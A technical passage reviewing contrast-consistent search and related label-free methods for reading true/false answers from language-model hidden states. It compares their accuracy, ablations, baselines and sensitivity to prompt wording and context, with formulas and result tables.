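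Finding the top principal component requires no random start or gradual training, so the result is the same every time. Like CCS, it leaves the sign ambiguous, because a direction and its opposite have the same variance. EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose between the two.

The method's main weakness is that truth may not be the feature with the greatest variance. It wasn't in Schouten and Bloem's readings at the full stop, though a later component still held the answer. The second component was 97% accurate for statements about cities and 92% accurate for product reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate for number comparisons. A researcher with labels can find the right component by testing each one, but the method itself gives no reason to look past the first.

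Schouten and Bloem also propose a closer substitute for CCS. They look for a direction along which the sum of the two halves varies little compared with the hidden states. Standard matrix algebra can find this direction in one step. On SNLI, again at the answer word, one version reached 82%, within the wide range of the 30 CCS runs. Where CCS gave stable results, the new method matched them almost exactly.

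### Looking for two peaks

Variance also depends on scale, which is partly arbitrary. A network could double all the values along one direction and halve them again in the next layer, and its outputs would be the same. The top principal component might change. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a second version, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It minimizes

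$$L(\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i \mid \theta^{\top}c_i < 0\} + \text{Var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i \mid \theta^{\top}c_i \ge 0\}}{\text{Var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i\}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the spreads within the negative and positive groups, and the denominator is the spread of all the values together.

Suppose four questions have the values −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 along one direction, and −3, −1, 1 and 3 along another. The variance is 4.01 along the first direction and 5 along the second, so the principal-component method would select the second. But the values along the first direction form two clear peaks, and the variance within each group is 0.01, which gives a loss of 0.005. Along the second direction, the variance within each group is 1, which gives a loss of 0.4. Multiplying all the values by ten would change the variances but not the losses.

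Like CCS, this search has no closed-form solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it from 20 random starts and kept the direction with the lowest loss. The search also doesn't determine which side of the direction means "yes". Any other property that divides the questions into two tight groups would give an equally low loss, so the search may find that property instead of the answer.

### How accurate the methods were in 2022

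Burns and colleagues compared these methods on ten datasets and six models, the largest of which had about 11 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 for COPA, which concerns causes and effects) and about nine templates per dataset. They trained on 60% of the questions and tested on the rest. As an upper limit, they also trained a logistic regression probe on the correct labels. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over datasets and templates.

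| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average of the five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Two-peak search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 90.5 |

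At the time, the notable result was that any method could do this well on hidden states without labels. CCS beat the calibrated outputs by 4.0 percentage points on average, and its accuracy varied less between templates. Most of the advantage came from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points better. Across the other four models, the average advantage was less than 2 points, and on one of them, RoBERTa, CCS was 2.2 points worse than the outputs.

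The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. Excluding it is reasonable, since this training gave its outputs an unfair advantage. However, the paper's abstract describes the 4-point gain as an average across six models, when it covers only five. With T0 included, the gain would be 1.2 points. T0's calibrated outputs were as accurate as a probe trained with labels and 13 points more accurate than CCS, so for this model the output is the better source of answers.

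The two simpler methods came within about a point of CCS. Burns and colleagues estimated the standard error of their averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that the CCS losses find a better direction than variance alone. The labelled probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the hidden states contained much more information about the answers than CCS extracted.

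These models are old, and none resembles a current chat model in size or training. The figures show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how accurate it would be on a model from 2026.

### The weak result for GPT-J

GPT-J is the model in the table most like current chatbots, because it is the only one that generates text purely by predicting the next token. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on it, 5.7 points above the calibrated outputs but 16.4 points below the labelled probe. A linear probe could therefore recover the information from GPT-J's hidden states, but CCS mostly failed to recover it.

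One possible reason is that Burns and colleagues read the last layer. In a model of this type, the last layer at the last token only needs to contain what helps predict the next token, which may not include whether the text so far is true. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested this idea by adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer. CCS then became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer but did better eight layers earlier. The same additions had no effect on UnifiedQA. The labelled probe still did well even at GPT-J's last layer, which this explanation doesn't account for.

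Later work suggests that finding the answer without labels is still possible in models of this type. Bashkansky and colleagues report improving CCS on them. Schouten and Bloem, reading a middle layer of Llama-2-7B at the answer word, got average accuracies of 93% on product reviews and 87% on film reviews. With the same model, they got only 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, so the difficulty of the task seems to matter as well as the type of model.

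### Training on a handful of pairs

CCS often needs only a few pairs, even though a linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and progressively more pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but sometimes even one gave good results. The results varied widely between datasets. They concluded that the direction is easy to find, which fits the success of the principal-component method.

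The experiment used a little more information than the number of pairs suggests. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained on the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which they needed labels to identify. With a single pair, the probe can have learned something only if the averages used for mean normalization came from a larger batch. Subtracting averages computed from that pair alone would turn both hidden states into zeros.

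### Software

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* warns that the code released with the 2022 paper has major bugs, both in the original repository and in a separate zip file. It recommends using either its own corrected version, which stays close to the code in the zip file, or a complete rewrite by EleutherAI.

The more convenient option today is a Python package by EleutherAI and collaborators, described in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025). A single command downloads a model and a dataset, extracts the hidden states, fits a probe at each layer and tests it on held-out questions. The package also trains probes on the correct labels for comparison. It offers the original CCS and a revised version that trains faster and handles the sign ambiguity with Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies a probe's score by one learned number and adds another, and a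 negative multiplier reverses the sign. Researchers normally fit both numbers to labelled examples.

However, the package uses VINC by default, so anyone who wants to reproduce CCS has to select it explicitly. VINC extends the principal-component method by also favouring directions along which paraphrases of a statement get similar values.

There is little evidence that VINC finds a better direction. EleutherAI tested VINC-S, a version that can also use labels, on the quirky models that answer truthfully for Alice and make errors for Bob. It trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for a version close to the plain principal-component method. A third method, which takes the direction from the average false example to the average true one,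 reached 0.63. EleutherAI describes the project's experiments as largely unsuccessful.

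## Which parts of the method do the work

CCS combines pairs of prompts, a normalization step that removes the average effect of the answer words, and a loss that rewards consistent and confident probabilities. The 2022 paper motivated CCS by the logical consistency of truth, but also showed that two methods without the CCS loss did almost as well. Later comparisons, and experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time, suggest that the pairs and the normalization account for most of the accuracy, though the loss sometimes matters.

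### Replacing the loss

The principal-component method keeps the pairs and the normalization but doesn't use the CCS loss. In Burns and colleagues' results, its average accuracy was 98.5% of that of CCS. Guessing would get 50%, so it is fairer to compare the gains over guessing. The principal-component method gained 20.1 points and CCS gained 21.2, so the simpler method kept 95% of the gain.

Those averages leave out T0 because it was trained on the test datasets, but that training matters less when comparing two label-free methods than when comparing CCS with T0's outputs. With T0 included, CCS scores 2.9 points higher than the principal component and 0.6 points higher than the two-peak search.

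The simpler methods also share CCS's resistance to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put questions with absurd answers before the prompt, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The principal component method lost only 2.1 points, and the two-peak search gained 3.4 points, twice CCS's gain.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, checked whether CCS and the principal component also give the same answers to individual questions. If two methods have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and make unrelated errors, they should agree on a share

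$$a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

of the questions. For two methods that are each 80% accurate, this is 68%. CCS and the principal component agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case tested. The researchers concluded that the consistency condition does little.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two unrelated methods would also agree more often than the formula predicts if the same questions were easy for both. The principal-component method also includes a form of consistency, because opposite values in the two halves increase the variance of their difference. The agreement therefore suggests that the particular CCS loss adds little, but it does not suggest that the opposition between the halves is unimportant.

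Farquhar and colleagues also used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the pair differences into two clusters. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, k-means and the principal component did at least as well as CCS at the layers tested. CCS may have been at a disadvantage, because Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of its random starts, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

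### What the pairs and the normalization contribute

Without pairs, the main variation in the hidden states could come from the subject or length of the questions. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) tested the effect of removing pairs on a related task, estimating a model's uncertainty when it answers questions about a given text. The prompts in each pair gave opposite instructions, such as "be honest" and "be a liar". Performance fell substantially when the principal components came from only one kind of prompt, or from ordinary prompts without pairs. This result supports pairing in general, but is only indirect evidence about answer-appended prompts.

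Mean normalization matters in different ways for the two methods. Leaving aside any rescaling, it changes the difference between the halves of every pair by the same vector:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) - (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Subtracting a constant doesn't change variance, so the top principal component stays the same and normalization only puts the cut-off between the two groups at zero. CCS also needs normalization because its loss depends on the values themselves, and a probe could otherwise meet both conditions by detecting the answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes normalization as removing the most salient feature of the pair differences, and adds clustering to remove other unwanted features.

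### Probes without any training

A more drastic test keeps the pairs and the normalization but skips training. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured the accuracy of the random directions from which CCS normally starts. The experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, with ten random seeds, and only datasets on which a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easy datasets, the random directions averaged 75%.

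A simplified model shows how large the truth feature must be for this to happen. Suppose each pair difference consists of a truth component, which is positive or negative depending on the right answer, and noise spread evenly over a large number of directions. Let $k^2$ be the variance of the truth component divided by the total variance of the noise. If each random direction gets credit for the better of its two possible signs, the average accuracy is

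$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan k}{\pi}$$

This equals 75% when $k = 1$, so to reach 75%, truth would have to account for half of all the variation in the differences. Real noise isn't spread evenly, but the calculation suggests that on these datasets the pairs had already made the right answer very prominent.

Burns replied in the comments on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the result was further evidence that truth is salient. He agreed that future work should include random probes as a baseline, but doubted they would do so well on most models and datasets. He also thought the post understated the benefit of training, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy reduces errors by a factor of five.

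### Twenty probes at right angles

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* also tested whether CCS finds the only direction that works, by training 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes, with an especially small drop on UnifiedQA. With all of UnifiedQA's datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%.

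The post took this to mean that there are at least 20 truth-like features and that it may be hard to tell which one represents the model's beliefs. Combinations of the probes often worked too, so the post estimated that choosing the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information.

Burns replied that several directions may yield the same classification. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different boundaries fit between them. In an example from the same discussion, every true text has the hidden state (1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is always right, and so is one that uses only the second. The two probes give identical answers even though their directions are orthogonal.

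The accuracies partly support Burns's reply. A probe that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 91% of the time must agree on at least 83% of the questions, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. But they could still disagree on harder questions outside these datasets, where nobody can check the answers.

A further experiment in the post removed the direction from the average false text to the average true one, and both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. In the two-number example, this direction is (1, 1), and removing it turns every hidden state into (0, 0). Burns took the result as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, which CCS detects without finding its exact direction. This seems the better reading of the two experiments. It means that CCS is a poor tool for removing information about truth from a model, since removing the first CCS direction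 left enough of it for the second probe to reach 91%.

### Loss on new questions

If the CCS loss explained the method's success, trained probes should have a low loss on new questions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* compared their loss with that of a probe that ignores its input and gives every text the same probability $p$. For this probe, the two parts of the loss add up to

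$$L(p) = (2p - 1)^2 + p^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$$

The derivative, $10p - 4$, is zero at $p = 0.4$, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The best constant is below 0.5 because the original confidence loss rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues used the symmetric version of the loss, for which 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good.

As described earlier, trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20 on new questions and were still mostly right. The original settings included weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. Without it, the loss on new questions was much worse, but accuracy fell only somewhat. Burns was not very concerned about this, because CCS needs no labels, so a researcher can include the questions of interest in the training set. He also cared more about accuracy than about loss. This is a reasonable defence of using CCS to classify answers, but not of using it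 to estimate probabilities.

### Removing one part of the loss

Schouten and Bloem examined the loss more directly. They tested Llama-2-7B on nine datasets, with 30 random starts for each. For the five datasets on which CCS worked well, they retrained the probe with only one part of the loss.

The confidence loss is supposed to prevent a probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. If that were its only purpose, other ways of preventing this should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem tried two, fixing the length of $\theta$ at 1 so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and excluding directions along which the training data didn't vary. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

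| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Statements about cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Product reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Removing the consistency loss lowered the average over the five datasets from 95.6% to 93.8%, while removing the confidence loss lowered it to 65.4%. The two changes did not make up for the missing confidence loss. The confidence loss alone could work here partly because these probes had no constant $b$, so with normalized hidden states they couldn't give every text a probability near 0.

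Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss favours probe directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. The loss is small when $\theta^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is far from zero, and if $\theta$ has a fixed length, this is possible only along directions where the hidden states are widely spread. On film reviews, probes trained with only the consistency loss had almost no component along the directions of highest variance. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top principal component of the hidden states (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

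### Consistency relative to variation

The consistency loss fails on its own because values near zero give probabilities near 0.5, which add up to nearly 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of the two halves of a pair along some direction, before the probe converts them to probabilities. Suppose they are 0.02 and 0.01 along one direction, and 2.0 and −1.8 along another. The second direction clearly separates the halves. But the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.502 along the first direction and 0.881 and 0.142 along the second, so their sum is closer to 1 along the first. The consistency loss is therefore about nine times lower along the first direction, even though both values there have the same sign.

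Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative contrast consistency, which means that the sum of the two values is small compared with the values themselves. Over all pairs, one way to measure this is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2)}$$

The result is 0 if the halves are always exact opposites and 2 if they are always identical. In the example, it is 1.8 for the first direction and about 0.006 for the second. The confidence loss only approximates this aim. It steers CCS away from directions with little variation, but also towards high-variance directions when the right answer lies along a lower-variance one.

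### Solving for the direction

The ratio has the further advantage that standard matrix algebra can minimize it directly. Let $X^+$ be a matrix whose rows are the normalized hidden states of the first halves, and $X^-$ the same for the second halves. Schouten and Bloem form a sum matrix and a difference matrix:

$$C = X^+ + X^-, \qquad D = X^+ - X^-$$

Features that the two halves share add up in $C$ and cancel in $D$, while features that are opposite in the two halves cancel in $C$ and add up in $D$. The directions to consider are the solutions of

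$$C^{\top}C\,\theta = \lambda\,(X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^-)\,\theta$$

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. Each solution $\theta$ is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the ratio for that direction. A standard routine finds all the solutions at once, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. The direction with the smallest $\lambda$ becomes the probe. Replacing $C$ with $D$ gives the same directions in reverse order, because the two ratios add up to 2 for every direction.

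A second version subtracts the variation instead of dividing by it. The quantity to minimize is then

$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2 - \sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

for a $\theta$ of length 1. The top principal component of the differences instead maximizes $\sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2) - 2\sum_i a_i b_i$. Its first term rewards variation whether or not the halves are opposite, and the subtraction version leaves that term out.

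This matters most when the researcher reads the hidden state at the full stop after the answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy at that position, with the range over the 30 CCS runs in brackets.

| Dataset | CCS, median | Top principal component | Subtraction version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Statements about cities | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 | 99 |
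| Product reviews | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| SNLI | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 (47–52) | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 57 (45–68) | 58 | 58 | 56 |

On the first three datasets, CCS and both new versions succeed but the principal component fails, which limits the claim that pairs and ordinary statistics are enough. The experiment that removed parts of the loss used readings at the answer word, where the pair differences already vary mostly with the right answer. The consistency loss may matter more at the full stop, where something else varies more than the right answer does.

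### Where the eigenvalue method still fails

On COPA and RTE, the new methods do little better than guessing at either position. The eigenvalues help explain the COPA result. If the pairs isolate a single contrast, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it does for product reviews, but for COPA two do. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest values along the first direction and found that this direction seemed to track whether an answer described something bad or good. For a prompt about a host who served dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3.

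The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run at the answer word (68%). The model therefore encoded some of the information, but labels were needed to show that the second direction was better. The eigenvalues were more spread out for SNLI, where CCS accuracy varied widely between random starts.

A researcher can examine the eigenvalues without labels and use them as a warning that a dataset contains several contrasts. A single large eigenvalue is less informative because it shows only that one contrast dominates. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from other yes/no features, and an eigenvalue doesn't identify the feature either.

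### Baselines for new methods

A new label-free method should first beat random probes that use the same normalized pairs and the same rule for choosing the sign. Comparing it with 50% would credit the method for what the pairs and the sign rule already provide. Canavan and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiments, comparing CCS and the principal component with random directions as the lower reference point and a labelled probe as the upper one. For each label-free probe, including the random ones, they chose the sign that gave the higher AUC, so all of them got the same help from the labels.

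Anyone who claims that a new loss is useful should also compare it with the top principal component and k-means on the same pairs. The eigenvalue method is a harder and more informative test at positions such as the full stop, where the principal component can fail badly. Reporting every random start, or choosing one by a rule that doesn't use labels, prevents a lucky run from deciding the comparison.

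Any claim that a probe finds something the model doesn't express still needs the model's calibrated outputs as a baseline. If the probe reads a middle layer, the baselines should also include early exit, which applies the model's output weights to a hidden state before the last layer. Bashkansky and colleagues added such baselines to the original CCS experiments to see where CCS helps. If a probe beats the final output but not early exit, the result shows the benefit of reading an earlier layer, which doesn't require contrast pairs or a special loss.

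## How wording and context change the reading

"Is 22+59=237?" and "Does 22+59 equal 237?" mean the same thing, so a method for reading a model's answer should give the same result for both. Prompt sensitivity is how much the result changes when only the wording does. Researchers usually measure it as the spread of accuracy across equivalent templates, but they can also count how many individual answers change from one template to another.

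### Stable accuracy and changing answers

These two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose a method answers four questions with each of two templates.

| Question | Right answer | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | No | No |
| Is the Moon a star? | No | Yes | No |

Both templates are 75% accurate, so the spread is zero, but half of the answers change. On yes/no questions, two templates disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the share $D$ of changed answers therefore satisfies

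$$|a_1 - a_2| \le D \le (1 - a_1) + (1 - a_2)$$

as long as the right-hand side is no more than 1. Two templates that are each 71.2% accurate, the average for CCS in the 2022 experiments, could agree on every question or disagree on up to 57.6% of them.

Burns and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across prompt templates. Their templates for news articles, for example, ranged from asking for the topic to asking which section of a newspaper would carry the article. For each model and dataset, they computed the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, then averaged the results. The average was 3.2 percentage points for CCS, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot scoring and 6.9 without calibration. CCS had the smaller spread on five of the six models. On T0, its spread was 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for calibrated zero-shot scoring.

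The comparison favours CCS somewhat, because each probe learned from all of a dataset's templates together and was then tested on new questions in wording it had already seen. A small spread can also come from a poor method, since one that always answers "Yes" scores 50% on a balanced dataset whatever the template. That doesn't account for CCS's advantage, because CCS was more accurate than the outputs on average, but it matters for weak results such as those on GPT-J. The simpler methods shared much of CCS's stability, with a spread of 4.1 points for the top principal component and 3.7 for the two-peak search.

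### A prefix of absurd answers

As mentioned earlier, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting seven absurdly answered questions before the prompt. In these answers, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and there are 3 "squigs" in a "bonk". They hoped a model would imitate the prefix and answer the next question falsely, even if it contained the right answer internally.

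The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the prefix.

| Model | Calibrated outputs | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

The claim that CCS is robust to misleading prompts rests mainly on UnifiedQA, where the outputs lost 9.5 points and CCS gained 1.7. On four of the other five models, the misleading prefix was worse for CCS than for the outputs, although most differences were small. Across RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J and T5, the outputs gained 0.2 points on average and CCS lost about half a point.

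Even for UnifiedQA, it isn't clear that false answers caused the drop in accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that the model may have been unused to prompts of this form. With the prefix, many of UnifiedQA's most likely outputs on film reviews were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. They took this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. However, zero-shot scoring compares only the two label words, so a number can take probability from both without changing which one scores higher. A model that copies the form of earlier answers also isn't necessarily copying their falsehood.

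CCS held up on the hidden states of UnifiedQA's encoder but not on those of its decoder. The result is therefore good evidence that one model's encoder kept usable information when an odd prefix disrupted the model's output, but weak evidence that CCS can find the right answer in a model that deliberately gives a false one. Burns and colleagues did not test that case.

### Text after the answer

CCS reads the last token, so text at the end of a prompt might do more harm than text at the beginning. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that adding "That's right!" after the answer harmed CCS more on GPT-J's last layer than on the layer eight before it. "Mark for this question:" had a similar effect, while a full stop made no difference. Without these phrases, the two layers gave about the same accuracy.

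The post's tentative explanation is that the last layer drops information that doesn't help predict the next token. Whether an answer is true may help predict what comes right after it, but may help less once "That's right!" has been added. A middle layer would still contain the information. The added phrases didn't affect UnifiedQA's encoder. That encoder passes its output to the decoder rather than predicting the next token, so its last layer wouldn't drop information for this reason.

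The labelled probe's continued success at GPT-J's last layer doesn't fit this account well, and neither does the effect of "Mark for this question:". That phrase should make the truth of the answer more relevant to the next token, because the mark depends on it. The added text may have changed which feature differed most between the two halves of a pair, so that CCS no longer identified the right answer. Schouten and Bloem found a similar pattern at the full stop, where the answer was still present but no longer accounted for the most variation. On either explanation, it is safer to read from a middle layer.

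### Three introductions to the same question

Farquhar and colleagues compared three plausible templates for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template gave a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and ended in "True" or "False". The literal template began with an instruction to interpret each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The professor template gave the same instruction but said that a Professor Smith had received it. Both instructions came from the original TruthfulQA paper, which used them to improve a model's answers.

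On Chinchilla, label-free methods did worse with the default template than with the other two. The difference was clearest for the principal component and k-means. The hidden states for true and false answers also formed clearer groups with the instruction. The effect was less consistent on other models. Accuracy on T5 mostly stayed near chance with all three templates.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods respond to irrelevant details. They argue that an instruction to take questions literally shouldn't affect a probe that detected the model's knowledge.

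However, the instruction may change what the question means. Suppose the question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the proposed answer is "seven years of bad luck". The answer is right as a report of a superstition but wrong as a claim about the physical world. If a model represents both evaluations correctly and the literal template determines which one applies, the reading should change.

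TruthfulQA can't easily distinguish these explanations because so many of its questions can also be read as asking about folklore. Sums would make a better test. Nobody needs an instruction to take "Is 22+59=237?" literally, so a large change in accuracy between templates on sums would support Farquhar and colleagues. The second explanation seems plausible for part of the effect, but someone without labels still can't measure the accuracy of the three templates, so they have to choose one without knowing which works best.

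### When the reading should depend on context

Some statements can't be judged without context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) told a model that it was looking at a picture, although it could not see one. They then gave it the premise that the description "Four children are playing in some water" was correct, followed by the hypothesis "The children are wet", which was labelled correct in one prompt of the pair and incorrect in the other. A reading near 0.5 is reasonable without the premise, and adding the premise should raise it. A second set of prompts used school science questions, which the model might already be able to answer without context.

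The researchers set out how a reading should respond to different premises:

- A supporting premise should not lower it, and a contradicting premise should not raise it.
- Random characters or an unrelated premise should leave it roughly unchanged.
- If the prompt calls a supporting premise incorrect, two responses are defensible. A model that accepts what the prompt says should stop treating the premise as support. A model that relies on its own knowledge should ignore the claim. Told that it is incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere, such a model would still conclude that New York's shortest day is in December.

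To measure the effect of irrelevant text, let $p(h)$ be the reading for the hypothesis alone, $p(h; q)$ the reading after the real premise and $p(h; \tilde{q})$ the reading after the irrelevant text. The error is

$$E = \frac{|p(h; \tilde{q}) - p(h)|}{|p(h; q) - p(h)|}$$

An error of 0 is ideal, and an error of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the reading as far as the real premise did. The table gives results for labelled logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, at their most accurate layers. The two middle columns show average readings for hypotheses the premise supports. Without any premise, the average reading over all hypotheses was about 0.50.

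| Dataset | Premises in training prompts | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| School science | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pictures | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pictures | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Relevant premises moved the readings in the right direction, even when the probe was trained only on bare questions. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer of this model at which a probe was accurate but unaffected by premises.

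Irrelevant text also changed the readings. For probes trained without premises, random characters had about as much effect as the real premise. The errors are averages of ratios, so pairs in which the real premise had little effect may have inflated them. For the pictures, the errors for unrelated premises are also harder to interpret, because a different description of the same picture can make it less likely that the picture contains wet children. This problem doesn't apply to random characters. The model's output probabilities had similar errors on the science questions (0.96 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises), so the problem of sensitivity to irrelevant text probably isn't limited to the probes.

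The picture examples also included a clear mistake. When the prompt called the supporting description incorrect, the probe trained with premises still gave the hypothesis a score of 0.81. The model had no picture to check and no relevant knowledge, so it had no good reason to keep treating the description as support.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to affect which of the two defensible responses it gives. Schouten and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-7B with and without this training. In the later layers of the instruction-trained version, the readings depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct. A probe on a chat model may therefore find what follows from the prompt, even where the model would judge the prompt's claims false if asked about them separately.

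In a further experiment on Llama-2-13B, the researchers changed the hidden states of the premises directly. Moving an affirmed premise towards "false" along the probe's direction made hypotheses it supported look less true and hypotheses it contradicted look more true, by at most about ten percentage points. So some of the dependence on context comes from how the model draws inferences rather than from probe error.

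### Measurements on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested stability on more recent open models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). For each set of altered statements, they measured how unlikely the text was under the model and how well a probe separated true statements from false ones.

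The researchers trained a new probe on each altered set, so a decline can't be due merely to an old probe failing on new wording. On simple facts, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three declined as the text became more unexpected, but P(True), which uses the model's output, declined faster than the probes, which use its hidden states.

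Larger models were not reliably more stable. With the non-linear probe, performance declined most steeply for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and least for Gemma 3 4B, though P(True) became slightly more robust with size. Performance also fell about as fast on exam questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer in the usual format doesn't guarantee that the model's internal answer is stable. Negated statements were a partial exception, since a non-linear probe trained on them did about as well as one trained on the originals.

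Haller and colleagues take these results as evidence that the knowledge itself is brittle, which may be too strong. A model could contain a fact but fail to evaluate a garbled statement of it by the last token, where the probes read. Automatic translation can also introduce errors, and it hurt the probes more than its small effect on the text's predictability would suggest. Whatever the cause, the probes work less well on these texts. The study used single texts. Contrast pairs would cancel the direct effect of a typo that both halves share, but they could not supply an evaluation that the model never made.

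Context also changes the direction in which true and false texts differ. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or reject a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response, then measured the angle between the resulting vectors, $v$ without the passage and $v_c$ with it:

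$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v}{\lVert v_c \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

An angle of 0° would mean the passage did not change the direction. At 60°, a probe along the old direction would pick up only half the length of the new vector, because cos 60° is 0.5. The old and new vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers. They came closest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, but never became identical. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the models this difference grew in the later layers.

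This is another reason to read a middle layer and to be careful about using a probe in a new context. But the angles don't measure truth alone, because both vectors include the average effect of choosing to support or reject, which the researchers didn't remove before subtracting the two hidden states. They also averaged angles for individual statements, and those angles can be large even if a direction fitted to many statements would change little.

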